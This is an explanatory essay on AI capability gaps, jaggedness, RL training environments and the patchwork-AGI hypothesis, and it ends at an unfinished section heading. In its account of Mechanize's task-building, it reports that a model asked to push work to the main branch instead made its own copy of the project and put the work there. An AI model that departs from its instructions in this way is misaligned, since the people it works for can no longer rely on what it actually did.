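# Whether AI capability gaps keep reopening, and what would count as evidence for or against patchwork AGI

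## What capability gaps, the task frontier and patchwork AGI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some kinds of work better than experts and fail at other work that looks no harder. On 25 November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published results for nine AI models, each of which wrote code to steer a simulated humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first. It did very well at playing a toy piano but did not get a single item of laundry into the washing machine, as Laurente-Ticong reported in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The models had trouble making the robot grasp objects. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

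People who follow AI explain this unevenness in two ways. On the *patchwork picture*, broad AI ability consists of many separately acquired skills. Developers close one gap after another, and new gaps appear as people use AI for new activities. On the rival view, the gaps close as a single general ability to learn grows. Which view is right affects how soon AI could take on a kind of work that nobody has prepared it for.

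### Gaps, jaggedness and the task frontier

A *capability gap* is all or part of an activity that an AI system does worse than a competent human, even though it does comparable work well. For example, a model that controls a robot well in other chores but falls short at laundry has a capability gap. A chess program that cannot write a letter does not have one, because it does nothing comparable to letter-writing.

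A capability gap can also be unreliability on tasks a model usually gets right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, tested 18 models on elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts were arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model got it right consistently, across variants and repeated runs. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra again scored highest, at 92.4%. For unattended work, where a model has to be right every time, this unreliability matters about as much as an inability would. But the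 figures do not show how common such mistakes are in ordinary use, because the team kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

A gap can also be one small part of a larger job. ShellBench, another test from November 2026, gives 100 everyday tasks to *agents*, AI models that use software tools over many steps. Agents running on the leading models failed about four in ten tasks, according to *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). In 79.5% of cases, agents overlooked that somebody had to pick up a child from school, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

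The unevenness of an AI system's abilities across tasks that humans find similarly hard is usually called *jaggedness*. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced the word's history on the mailing list of the American Dialect Society. In September 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem about as difficult but are beyond its reach. On 25 July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed "jagged intelligence" for the same pattern. His example was that models able to solve complex maths problems had just given the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.

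People are uneven too, so a measure of jaggedness needs a human yardstick. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed one. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which is the typical spread among people:

z = (x − μ) / σ

They then cap z, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result does not swamp the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these capped scores over all N tasks:

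J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where z̄ is their mean. In their worked example Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stood at 1.99 in competition maths and −1.02 in visual puzzles, which gives J = 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, stood at 2.29 and 0.47, which gives J = 0.91. On these two tasks the newer model is both better and smoother.

J doesn't measure how capable a model is overall. A model that is equally poor at everything scores 0, while a model that is far better than people at maths and slightly better at everything else is jagged but has no capability gaps. J also depends on which tasks are on the list. The fall from 1.50 to 0.91 came from catching up on a single visual test, and any calculation over a fixed list will miss gaps in work that the list leaves out.

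Such work lies at the *task frontier*, the edge of the activities people try to give to AI. This frontier shifts as systems improve and as new kinds of work appear. The frontier in the 2023 paper instead divides what AI can do from what it cannot.

Mathematics shows how far the task frontier can move. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts that about five years ago, researchers at OpenAI were elated when a model scored 55% on a test of grade-school problems. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023 OpenAI's top model passed that test easily, and people moved on to the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and then to competition problems. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, and then several hundred other open problems. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers,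 2026), written in August of that year, still argued that language models were not better than all humans at all of mathematics, because they work so fast that there would otherwise be a flood of results. Several hundred solved problems look rather like that flood, and Gowers had warned readers that the post would soon be of interest mainly as a record of the month in which it was written.

### How a model acquires its skills

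A current model acquires its skills in stages, and people do different work at each. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the early stages in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. In *pretraining*, developers give a neural network, a very large adjustable mathematical function, a stretch of text with the last word missing. The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the word that came next in the text more probable. The developers repeat this over a vast body of text. The network picks up whatever skills help it predict the text, without anyone listing them in advance.

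That can include skills that have little to do with language. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, uses the 15 puzzle as a small example, where a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia invented a language of 17 symbols. Each "sentence" records a scrambled board in 16 symbols, then the tile to slide at each step, then a full stop once the puzzle is solved. Predicting the next symbol amounts to choosing the next move.

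After pretraining, human workers compare the model's answers, and developers use those preferences to train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Developers then train the model by trial and error, which is called *reinforcement learning* (RL). They build an *RL environment*, which is a simulated task with a grader, such as a programming problem with checks that the finished code must pass. The model makes many attempts, the grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

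Reinforcement learning (RL) works best where a computer can check the answer. It has driven the gains in coding and maths but is harder to apply where success is less well defined, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The same reporting covers a trial in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had models design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful.

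The suspicion of patching comes mainly from this stage, because people choose and build the environments. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) describes teams in AI laboratories building environments close to what the standard tests, or *benchmarks*, cover, which produces spikes of ability there. Morris and colleagues also think that RL may make models more jagged, but they propose this as something to measure and have not shown it. The number of environments developers need depends on *transfer*, the extent to which training a model on some tasks improves its performance on tasks it was not trained on. If transfer is strong, a modest collection of environments could serve thousands of activities, but if it is weak, developers will need a new environment for almost every activity.

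Finally, the *harness* is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. Its effect can be large. In ShellBench, Meta's model Muse Wonder Full completed 56% of attempts in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in another called Claude Code, UA.News reported. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled real robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. After the control software was replaced, the same model succeeded in all 10, with a median time of 4 minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the experiment shows that what looks like a gap in a model may be in the harness, where engineers can close it without any training.

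### What AGI means, and two kinds of patchwork

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. From here on it means a general-purpose AI system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, the definition used in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compares several others. Researchers at Google DeepMind require performance at the level of the median skilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty co-authors listed ten cognitive abilities and scored models against people on each, with 100% as the human level. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57%.

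How close AI is to AGI depends on the definition. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by Mollick in One Useful Thing, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. An AI that can't do laundry could meet that standard, but not the one set by Tomašev and colleagues. If AGI must be able to do *any* routine task, a single remaining gap rules it out, whereas if it need only do *most* tasks, gaps could keep reopening for decades after AGI arrives. Two people can therefore agree about every gap and still disagree about how near AGI is. The stricter wording takes every gap into account, but it puts AGI further off.

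*Patchwork AGI* is ambiguous in a different way. In the *training version*, the patchwork is a single model whose developers find the skills it lacks and train it to have them. In the *network version*, general ability first appears in a group of specialised agents that pass work to one another, though no single agent is general. Tomašev and colleagues use the name for this second hypothesis.

Either version could be true while the other is false. If developers patch a single model until it can do every routine human task before any group of agents can, the training version would be right and the network version would be wrong about where AGI first appears. Alternatively, models might learn broadly, with little patching, but stop somewhat short of full generality. If businesses then mostly buy cheap specialised agents because the best models cost too much for everyday jobs, as Tomašev and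 colleagues expect, a network might get to AGI first even though nobody had trained in the skills one at a time. The paper allows that the agents could even be copies of one underlying model with different tools and harnesses. So if a team of agents outperforms each of its members, that is some evidence for the network version but no evidence about how the members acquired their skills.

### Three claims about gaps

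People who discuss jaggedness often conflate three claims: that AI abilities are uneven now, that new gaps appear after old ones close, and that each new gap requires its own human work to close.

It is hard to dispute that AI abilities are uneven now. Besides the mugs and the laundry, ordinary office work is another example. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. But present unevenness doesn't show what will happen next, because both the patchwork picture and its rival allow for it.

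The appearance of new gaps after old ones close is a weak test of the patchwork picture, because a general learner also fails at the edge of what it can do. A gifted student may master school algebra, struggle with university analysis and get nowhere with an open problem, but nobody concludes from this that the student's mind is a patchwork. Testers also look for tasks that models fail, so they will find some whatever causes the failures. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its set, and Kelly and colleagues removed questions that all their trial models could already answer.

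AI capability gaps seem to fall in odd places, and some come back after people thought them closed. A student who masters analysis does not then miscount coffee mugs, but thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what its user wanted. This is some reason to doubt that such models are general learners, though a general learner with a strange education would also fail in strange places. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 cites a leading model that solves graduate-level physics questions but reads analog clocks correctly only about half the time. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) attributes this partly to the photographs of clocks on the internet, which mostly show the same few times, such as ten past ten.

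The two views do disagree about how much human work each new task requires. Suppose that a year from now a successor to GPT-6.2 Astra can load a washing machine without difficulty. If the patchwork view is right, people will have built simulated laundry rooms, written graders and added grasping tools to the harness, and they will have to do similar work again before the model can make beds. If the rival view is right, the model will manage both tasks after a little practice. The laundry scores before and after could be identical in the two cases, so telling them apart would require knowing what people did in between.

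The patchwork picture assumes that people do the work of closing each gap, but AI systems can do some of it themselves. Artificial Analysis gave each model five practice runs per task, in which the model could develop strategies and save instructions for later, and Codex, OpenAI's coding software, produced the new control tools in the Robocurve experiment. A system that writes its own patches may still need one for every gap, but if it can do this without human labour, the gaps will not delay it for long in the way the patchwork picture predicts. It would still be unfair to require zero human effort, because a competent person who is new to a job also needs instructions, examples and correction. The hours people spend preparing an AI system mean little unless they are compared with the hours it takes to prepare that newcomer.

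## The case that capability gaps keep reopening

An industry now finds things that leading AI models do badly, builds practice tasks for them and sells the tasks to AI laboratories. People who hold the patchwork view treat this industry as their best evidence. They also argue that laboratories would not buy these tasks if general learners were close, that most work leaves nothing behind for a model to practise on, and that every improvement in AI leads people to try something new.

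### Closing one gap

Mechanize, a company of about 35 people, makes programming tasks for reinforcement learning. In *What working at Mechanize is like*, the company tells job applicants which failures of leading models it hopes to find. In one, a model adds a working feature to an application used in several languages, but writes the text directly into the page, where the translation system can't reach it. A careful colleague would send the code back to be fixed.

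To turn a failure like this into a task, an engineer supplies the application's code, writes a prompt asking for the feature, and builds a grader in two parts. Software tests check that the feature works. They are reliable, but the prompt has to spell out whatever they check. A second language model grades the work against a *rubric*, a list of other criteria, such as whether the wording can be translated. The rubric leaves more freedom in how to solve the task, but the second model may give the same work different marks each time.

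Getting the grader right usually takes the longest. The engineer runs leading models on the task and reads their attempts to check that they fail because of a lack of skill rather than an unfair task. One unfair task required a model to push its finished work to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the project and put the work there. The grader checked only the original, so the model scored zero.

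A laboratory can then train its model on the task, provided the model sometimes solves it. If the model's attempts all fail or all succeed, there is no difference between them to learn from. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), published by Epoch AI, draws on Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build environments. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. One said a laboratory might discard a task once the model succeeds on about 70% of its attempts, and move on to harder ones.

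Some skills have no obvious test. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer whose model makes ugly slides. A data company builds a working copy of PowerPoint, then hires management consultants and professional designers to write the rubric or to grade sample decks. The model practises in the copy until its slides are good. According to ChinaTalk, when a model suddenly starts working well in Slack or Google Docs, the developer has trained it there.

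In Mechanize's guide, an engineer spends a week on one task, and an environment can hold many tasks. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, instead reads the guide as saying that one engineer spends a week patching one observed failure and produces an environment. Mechanize wants each task to be difficult in several ways at once, and its engineers mostly direct AI agents and write little code by hand. Patching one missing skill could therefore take less than a week of human work, because one task exercises several skills, or far more, because a model may need many tasks to acquire one skill.

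Mechanize advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for its software engineers, so a week of an engineer's time costs about $5,800 to $7,700. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare, very complex programming tasks at $20,000. Mechanize's tasks must be near the expensive end, unless the company sells the same task to several laboratories. Shared sales are common enough to be priced separately, and two founders said that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a shared one.

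The environment in which a model attempts a task costs extra. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Such a copy can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a programming environment often contains just one. Coding and mathematics came first, but demand is now growing fast for environments that cover office work, such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. The buyers are the leading laboratories and smaller developers such as Cursor, though many also build environments themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that the difficulty lies in managing experts and checking their work rather than in finding them.

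Computing costs push laboratories towards carefully made tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which Mechanize published, did the sum for a task on which each attempt produces 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models write in. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per training run, the cost is

500,000 × ($15 ÷ 1,000,000) × 64 = $480

and a laboratory that uses the task in five runs spends $2,400. A buyer who saves money on a shoddy task wastes the computing. In August 2025 they predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Mechanize had an interest in that forecast, and the range that Barber and Denain reported five months later was still mostly below it.

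AI laboratories are buying a great deal of human labour. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) cites a financial document obtained by The Information, which shows that Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and grade models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, which suggests that this one company paid experts about $400 million in six months.

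These figures, though, cover only the gaps that somebody paid to close, so they would miss any other activities a model learned as a side effect of the same training. Vendors disagree about how much models generalise in this way. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which also sells environments, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that some generalisation occurs but has "fundamental limitations". Reed concedes in a footnote that Mechanize appears to expect reinforcement learning to generalise.

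Patching does not have to be slow, either. Reed quotes a remark that scaling up models used to yield whole bundles of capabilities, whereas now people put in work to unlock each one. The remark comes from Zhengdong Wang's *2024 letter* (2024), where Wang attributes it to AI doubters. He answers that processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s, but computers kept improving because engineers found other ways to make them faster. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng describes progress as piecemeal and laborious but expects it to stay rapid.

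### What laboratories' purchases reveal

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that laboratories' spending on training shows they expect their models to keep learning poorly from experience, though they seldom say so. Laboratories train models to browse the web and to build financial models in Excel, and they pay for a copy of PowerPoint for models to practice on. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use before they start work. Either models will soon learn such things on the job too, and the training is pointless, or they won't, and AGI is not imminent.

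Patel illustrates the difference with a dinner conversation. A biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a microscope slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel thought the reply missed the point. A job contains a hundred such small tasks a day, and they change from one day to the next. Patel argues that it is impractical to build a separate training programme for each, such as one for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides, whereas a human assistant learns these tasks from a few corrections.

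Robots are a second example. With very little practice, people can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough for many chores. Patel concludes that robots lack software that learns as people do. Without it, developers have to visit a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

One possible defence of the laboratories is that teaching a common skill once, centrally, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it on the job. Patel accepts this for browsers and other widely used tools, but thinks it leaves out the company-specific knowledge that most jobs depend on. Another defence is that this training will help produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn properly. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem,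 and adds that an AI researcher would not need a consultant's skill at making slides.

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the post Patel draws on, raises the same suspicion by comparing current AI training to the *expert systems* of the 1980s. Companies built those systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as explicit rules. Millidge sees this happening again on a large scale, with doctors and PhDs writing questions, example answers and worked reasoning that developers train models to imitate. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes such work by Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She presents cases from decades of practice to a model, as a patient might and as a doctor might, and steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe.

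Millidge's main evidence is a comparison of two open models. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to data aimed at the skills that people test. He argues that if models need such targeted data, they still lack the core of learning that AGI requires. But he calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes" and says it shifted his expectations only slightly towards a later AGI. As a proper test, he proposes training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on 2022 data and, separately, on 2025 data, with equal computing, to see whether the change in design or data matters more.

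The comparison with expert systems fails in one respect, because a rule in an expert system applied only to the cases its author had foreseen, while a neural network stores everything it learns in the same weights. Practice at one task can therefore improve performance on others, and Chiao's corrections may help with patients Chiao never imagined. The size of the payroll doesn't show whether this transfer happens.

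A simpler weakness in Patel's dilemma is that patches make money now. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on whatever is valuable and easy to measure, and expected demand for office tasks to explode for that reason. At the prices their interviewees gave, a faithful copy of a spreadsheet program with 200 tasks at $1,000 each would cost about $500,000 in total. A laboratory that won one large corporate customer with it could recover that within months, so the purchase would make sense even for a laboratory that expected a general learner in three years.

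Environments also lose their value quickly. ChinaTalk reports that vendors try to sell each one to as many customers as possible before better models make it useless. A laboratory that buys one is probably betting that no model will pick up the skill unaided in the next year or so. The purchase is evidence of what laboratories expect, but only over that short period. Patel expects models to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do, and AGI to arrive within a decade or two, so even he does not think gaps will keep reopening indefinitely.

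### Work that leaves no record

Reed argues that for most work, laboratories cannot get the material they would need to train AI. His essay considers a scenario in which automated AI researchers in a data centre improve their successors until they are superhuman at everything. He thinks the successors would instead become superb at programming and disappoint elsewhere.

The argument starts with the claim that models become good at what they can practise. Programmers have left a vast public record of their work, because sites such as GitHub store their code and each change they made to it. For most other occupations, the internet offers descriptions, commentary and advice. Nothing like GitHub exists for closing a funding round or negotiating with a militia. Reed compares training a model on what people write about such activities to training a chess program on commentary without showing it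 any games. A model that learned more from each example would do little better, because there are no examples to learn from.

Reed sees two obstacles to simulating the missing practice in the data centre. First, the automated researchers would have no reliable way to tell whether their successor had improved. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. Second, some of the information does not exist until people act. For example, nobody knows which restaurant customers will come back to until somebody opens it. Reed credits this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices bring together knowledge no central planner could collect. The practice material must therefore come from deployment, which means putting AI to work in the economy and learning from what happens.

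Reed's chess comparison does not quite support his argument. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program he has in mind, studied no human games. It played against itself, and the rules determined who had won. Similarly, nobody had written down solutions to the open mathematical problems that AI has since solved. A model needs a trustworthy score, and a record of past human work is only one way to get it. Reed's argument therefore applies only to work that is hard to score. Wang made the same distinction in the letter, predicting that AI would succeed at every evaluation researchers can state and fall short on capabilities they struggle to state.

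Laboratories have also started paying people to create records where they are missing. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data companies, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a single record of someone using a piece of software, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete record of a piece of work. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan. But buyers have become more selective, and some blacklisted suppliers of messy records after checking how the data affected their models.

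Other companies invent workplaces to train AI agents. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces* summarises a report in The Atlantic about Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer. The data company Turing created it, with accounts, performance reviews, internal emails and office gossip, so that agents can practise running a business. A simulated lawsuit over a death in an assisted-living facility comes with more than 100 made-up documents. Agents can learn from these simulations where people keep information and how to piece it together, but not whether anyone would buy the pillows.

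Reed allows for some of this, writing that laboratories could build factories and have their workers wear cameras, though it would be slow and expensive. Bought records and invented companies count against the claim that only deployment can supply the practice material, but not against the patchwork picture, since somebody has to record or invent each kind of work separately. A harder objection to that picture is that human beginners have no record of their future job either. They read some advice, start work and learn. Reed's argument shows that any learner has to go where the work is, but not how long it must stay there before it is useful. He replies that researchers could not develop a good method of learning on the job without a wide range of real problems to try it on. That seems right, but a method that had worked on many kinds of real jobs might need little help with the next.

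In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner reaches a similar expectation by looking at particular jobs. Like Reed, she first points out that some work is hard to score. It may take years to learn whether a business strategy worked, and it is hard to say what would count as the right set of summer camps for three children. She adds that other work depends on context that does not fit easily into a prompt. A colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University has to know several clumsy computer systems, which guidance documents are out of date, whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or telephone them. Toner expects that a system built to handle this at Georgetown would have to be built again elsewhere.

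AI agents that deal with the open web or a hostile army also face people trying to make them fail, which AI used for scientific research does not. Office jobs also involve more physical work than people assume. An event planner, for example, does better after walking around the venue. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, finds that they don't quite work and builds others. It is hard to see how an adviser without decades of such tinkering could direct him over a video call.

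Opponents are the surest source of new gaps, because an attacker who finds one trick blocked will look for another. But people fall for new tricks too, so these gaps do little to distinguish a patchwork from a general learner. The Georgetown example distinguishes them better. A new grants manager learns the systems and the colleagues within weeks, without anyone building a copy of the university for practice. The patchwork picture predicts that AI systems will still need a custom-built set-up at each institution. Toner does not claim that they always will. She says that none of these things is impossible for AI and that it is probably improving at many of them, but she doubts that the improvements will all arrive together.

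### New uses and new kinds of work

The blog post *Does "generalization" generalize?*, by shash42, argues that the list of gaps would grow even if laboratories patched every gap now on it. Developers can now train a model towards almost any kind of task they can describe, but the number of kinds multiplies as the details combine. With 20 job functions, 20 software tools and 20 industries, there are 8,000 combinations, and everyone wants something slightly different. Whenever a model becomes capable in one area, people try it on new problems and discover new gaps. Reed passes on a related idea from Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, that AI may itself change which tasks the economy needs, so that a developer who does not deploy its models cannot tell what to train next.

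Companies that sell training environments already have to keep making them harder. Halluminate, a nine-person firm that builds simulated finance work, has four leading American laboratories among its customers, according to Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*. In August 2026 it tested seven leading models on 88 tasks based on real company takeovers, and the best averaged 51%. One task involved revising a contract from 160 files, 21 emails and minutes from four meetings while the terms of the deal kept changing. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that environments must become about twice as complex every six to eight months to keep improving the best models, as Inc. Russia reports. At that rate, they would be about three to four times as complex after a year. This fits the patchwork picture, but a fast general learner would also need ever harder exercises.

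Economists have measured how much new work appears over longer periods. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles and found that roughly 60% of workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that had not existed in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, attribute about half of American employment growth after 1980 to faster growth in occupations with new job titles. In their model, automation takes tasks from workers, while new tasks, at which people have the advantage, give them other work.

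For the patchwork picture, this means no fixed list of activities stays complete. A developer who had automated every job in the 1940 index would have missed most of the work Americans do today. But the change is slow by AI standards. If the share of employment in the old kinds of job fell steadily from 100% to 40% over those 78 years, it shrank by a little over 1% a year. Job titles understate the change, since the duties of a secretary or a nurse have changed greatly under the same name. AI may also speed up the change. Even so, developers would have years to deal with most new occupations, whereas Halluminate's environments go stale in six to eight months.

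The economic figures also don't show whether AI would be bad at the new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, rather than show by testing machines, that people have the advantage in new tasks. That advantage presumably rests on people's ability to learn unfamiliar work with little training, which is the ability in dispute. A machine with that ability could take the new jobs as they appeared.

Whether gaps keep reopening depends largely on whether models can combine skills they already have. The same post that warns of exploding combinations also reports that models cope with many requests unlike their training, especially in coding and when a request combines things they have already seen. If models needed no extra practice to combine skills, a developer could teach the 60 ingredients one by one instead of all 8,000 combinations. But the developer will never finish if each combination needs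 its own practice. People can usually combine skills with little extra practice. The first wind turbine technicians, for example, had no predecessors to copy, but they could already climb a ladder and read a wiring diagram.

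## The case that patches can add up to general ability

If skills combine easily, a limited number of patches could cover an almost unlimited number of activities. People who expect this describe two ways it could happen. Each skill that developers train into a single model might make the next one easier to learn, until a new activity needs hardly any training. Or many agents, each good at a few things, might pass work to one another and together do what none of them could do alone.

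### A pipeline for missing skills

Models need so much expert-made data that Beren Millidge suspects they lack the core of learning. A commenter on the forum LessWrong read the same facts the opposite way, replying that AI companies are building a pipeline. The companies identify valuable skills that their models lack, make data or environments to teach those skills, and add them to the next big training run. The resulting models would still need far more data than a person to learn anything, so the commenter does not call them AGI. But the commenter thinks the pipeline might automate most jobs within about a decade, and then automate new jobs as they come up.

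Gaps would keep reopening under this pipeline, but perhaps too briefly to matter. On average, the number of open gaps equals the number that appear each year multiplied by the years it takes to close one. Suppose 100 new kinds of work appear each year. If the pipeline takes two years to close each gap, about 200 are open at any time; if it takes three months, about 25 are. Those 25 gaps would rule out AGI only under the stricter definition, which requires the ability to do every routine task.

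The commenter also thinks that patching might eventually become unnecessary. Once models are big enough and have been trained on enough different tasks, each new task may take less training, until they need only a few examples, as people do. The commenter calls this "escape velocity". The models would then be AGI in the sense that matters, although they would have used far more data than a person.

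A made-up example shows how much this could save. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours of human work to prepare a model for its first activity. Without transfer, the 8,000 combinations of job, tool and industry described earlier would take 8 million hours. Now suppose that every doubling in the number of activities a model has learned cuts the hours for the next one by 20%. The hours for the nth activity are then

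h(n) = 1,000 × n^(−0.322)

and all 8,000 together take about 650,000 hours. That is a huge saving, but it isn't escape velocity. The last activity still takes about 55 hours, and to halve that figure the model would have to learn almost nine times as many activities. Effort per activity can fall steadily for years and still be well above what a competent newcomer needs.

The commenter cites Claude getting better at the video game Pokémon without training on it as evidence of transfer. This is weak evidence, since the internet is full of Pokémon guides and, as the commenter notes, companies reveal little about their training data. Forethought's more recent *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) still describes generalisation from reinforcement learning as fairly limited. Models might also transfer the wrong lessons. Another commenter suggests that if simulated websites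 have more bugs than real ones, agents may learn to blame the website when a click does nothing, even if they clicked in the wrong place. The commenter thought this was probably not happening, but the possibility is a reason to check whether more patches always help.

AI can also do some of the patching. Building environments is largely programming, which AI already speeds up, so the pipeline is already partly automated. The commenter suggests treating the whole automated company as the learner. Even if its models learn inefficiently, the company could master a field faster than a person. For example, AI advanced in two years through a range of mathematical ability that takes human students several times as long to cover. This comparison favors the company, since it sets thousands of staff and enormous computing power against a single student. Still, except in work that is hard to score,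 a fully automated pipeline could close gaps with little human effort, even if learning one task didn't help with others.

### Using patches to find a better way to learn

The commenter adds that even if current methods never reach AGI, they might speed up AI research enough to bring the necessary new methods within years instead of decades. Forethought, a research organisation, makes a fuller version of this argument by distinguishing a trained network from the *learning algorithm*, the procedure that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. A laboratory could therefore patch its models for AI research alone, and those models could design an algorithm that learns any job from as few examples as a person needs.

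Reed objected that researchers could not develop such an algorithm without a wide range of real problems to try it on. In response, Forethought proposes developing it on one set of digital tasks, such as coding and maths, and testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or a government's convoluted IT systems. If it copes with those, it will probably cope with physical and office work too. This plan is reasonable for work that a computer can simulate and score, but less convincing for negotiations or management, where Reed's point about missing feedback still applies.

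The new algorithm would still need data about each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people per job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience. Covering 1,000 occupations at once would take a million people. Skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the only person in that role. Many companies might also refuse to share records that give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects exclusive deals to solve this, with each AI learning from one company's data and working only for that company. Each workplace would again need a separate arrangement.

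The plan also needs patches to get started. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, Forethought expects developers may have to build training data for most parts of AI research before AI can automate that research.

### What the pipeline's defender wanted to measure

The LessWrong commenter gave the pipeline view "substantial weight" without claiming to know that it was right, and listed some quantities that would help to decide. These included how much it would cost to give every major job the treatment that maths and coding are getting, and how far that cost will fall as AI automates parts of the pipeline. They also included how much models already generalise, and whether their "generalization radius" is growing as they become smarter and train on more varied tasks or has levelled off. The radius may instead depend only on how well a model predicts text in pretraining, in which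 case varied practice would not widen it.

The generalization radius is how far a task can differ from a model's training tasks before the model fails. If tasks are points on a map and each patch is a disc covering the tasks around it, doubling every disc's radius quadruples its area, so a quarter as many patches can cover the map. Real tasks differ in many more than two ways. If they differ in d independent ways, doubling the radius divides the number of patches by 2ᵈ, which is about 1,000 when d is 10. Even a 10% increase in the radius would then cut the number by more than half. This is only an analogy, since nobody knows how to measure distances between tasks, but it explains why a slight disagreement about transfer can lead to an enormous one about how much patching remains.

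Even patches that covered every task might not add up to general ability, because somebody has to decide which tasks a project needs and notice when the pieces no longer fit together. Another participant in the discussion cites Steve Newman's blog post "A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks" for this objection. The participant expected that by 2030 AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person one to three years, and 80% of the time at tasks that take one to three months, but thought this would not be enough to replace managers, and perhaps not most other workers either.

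### A network of specialists

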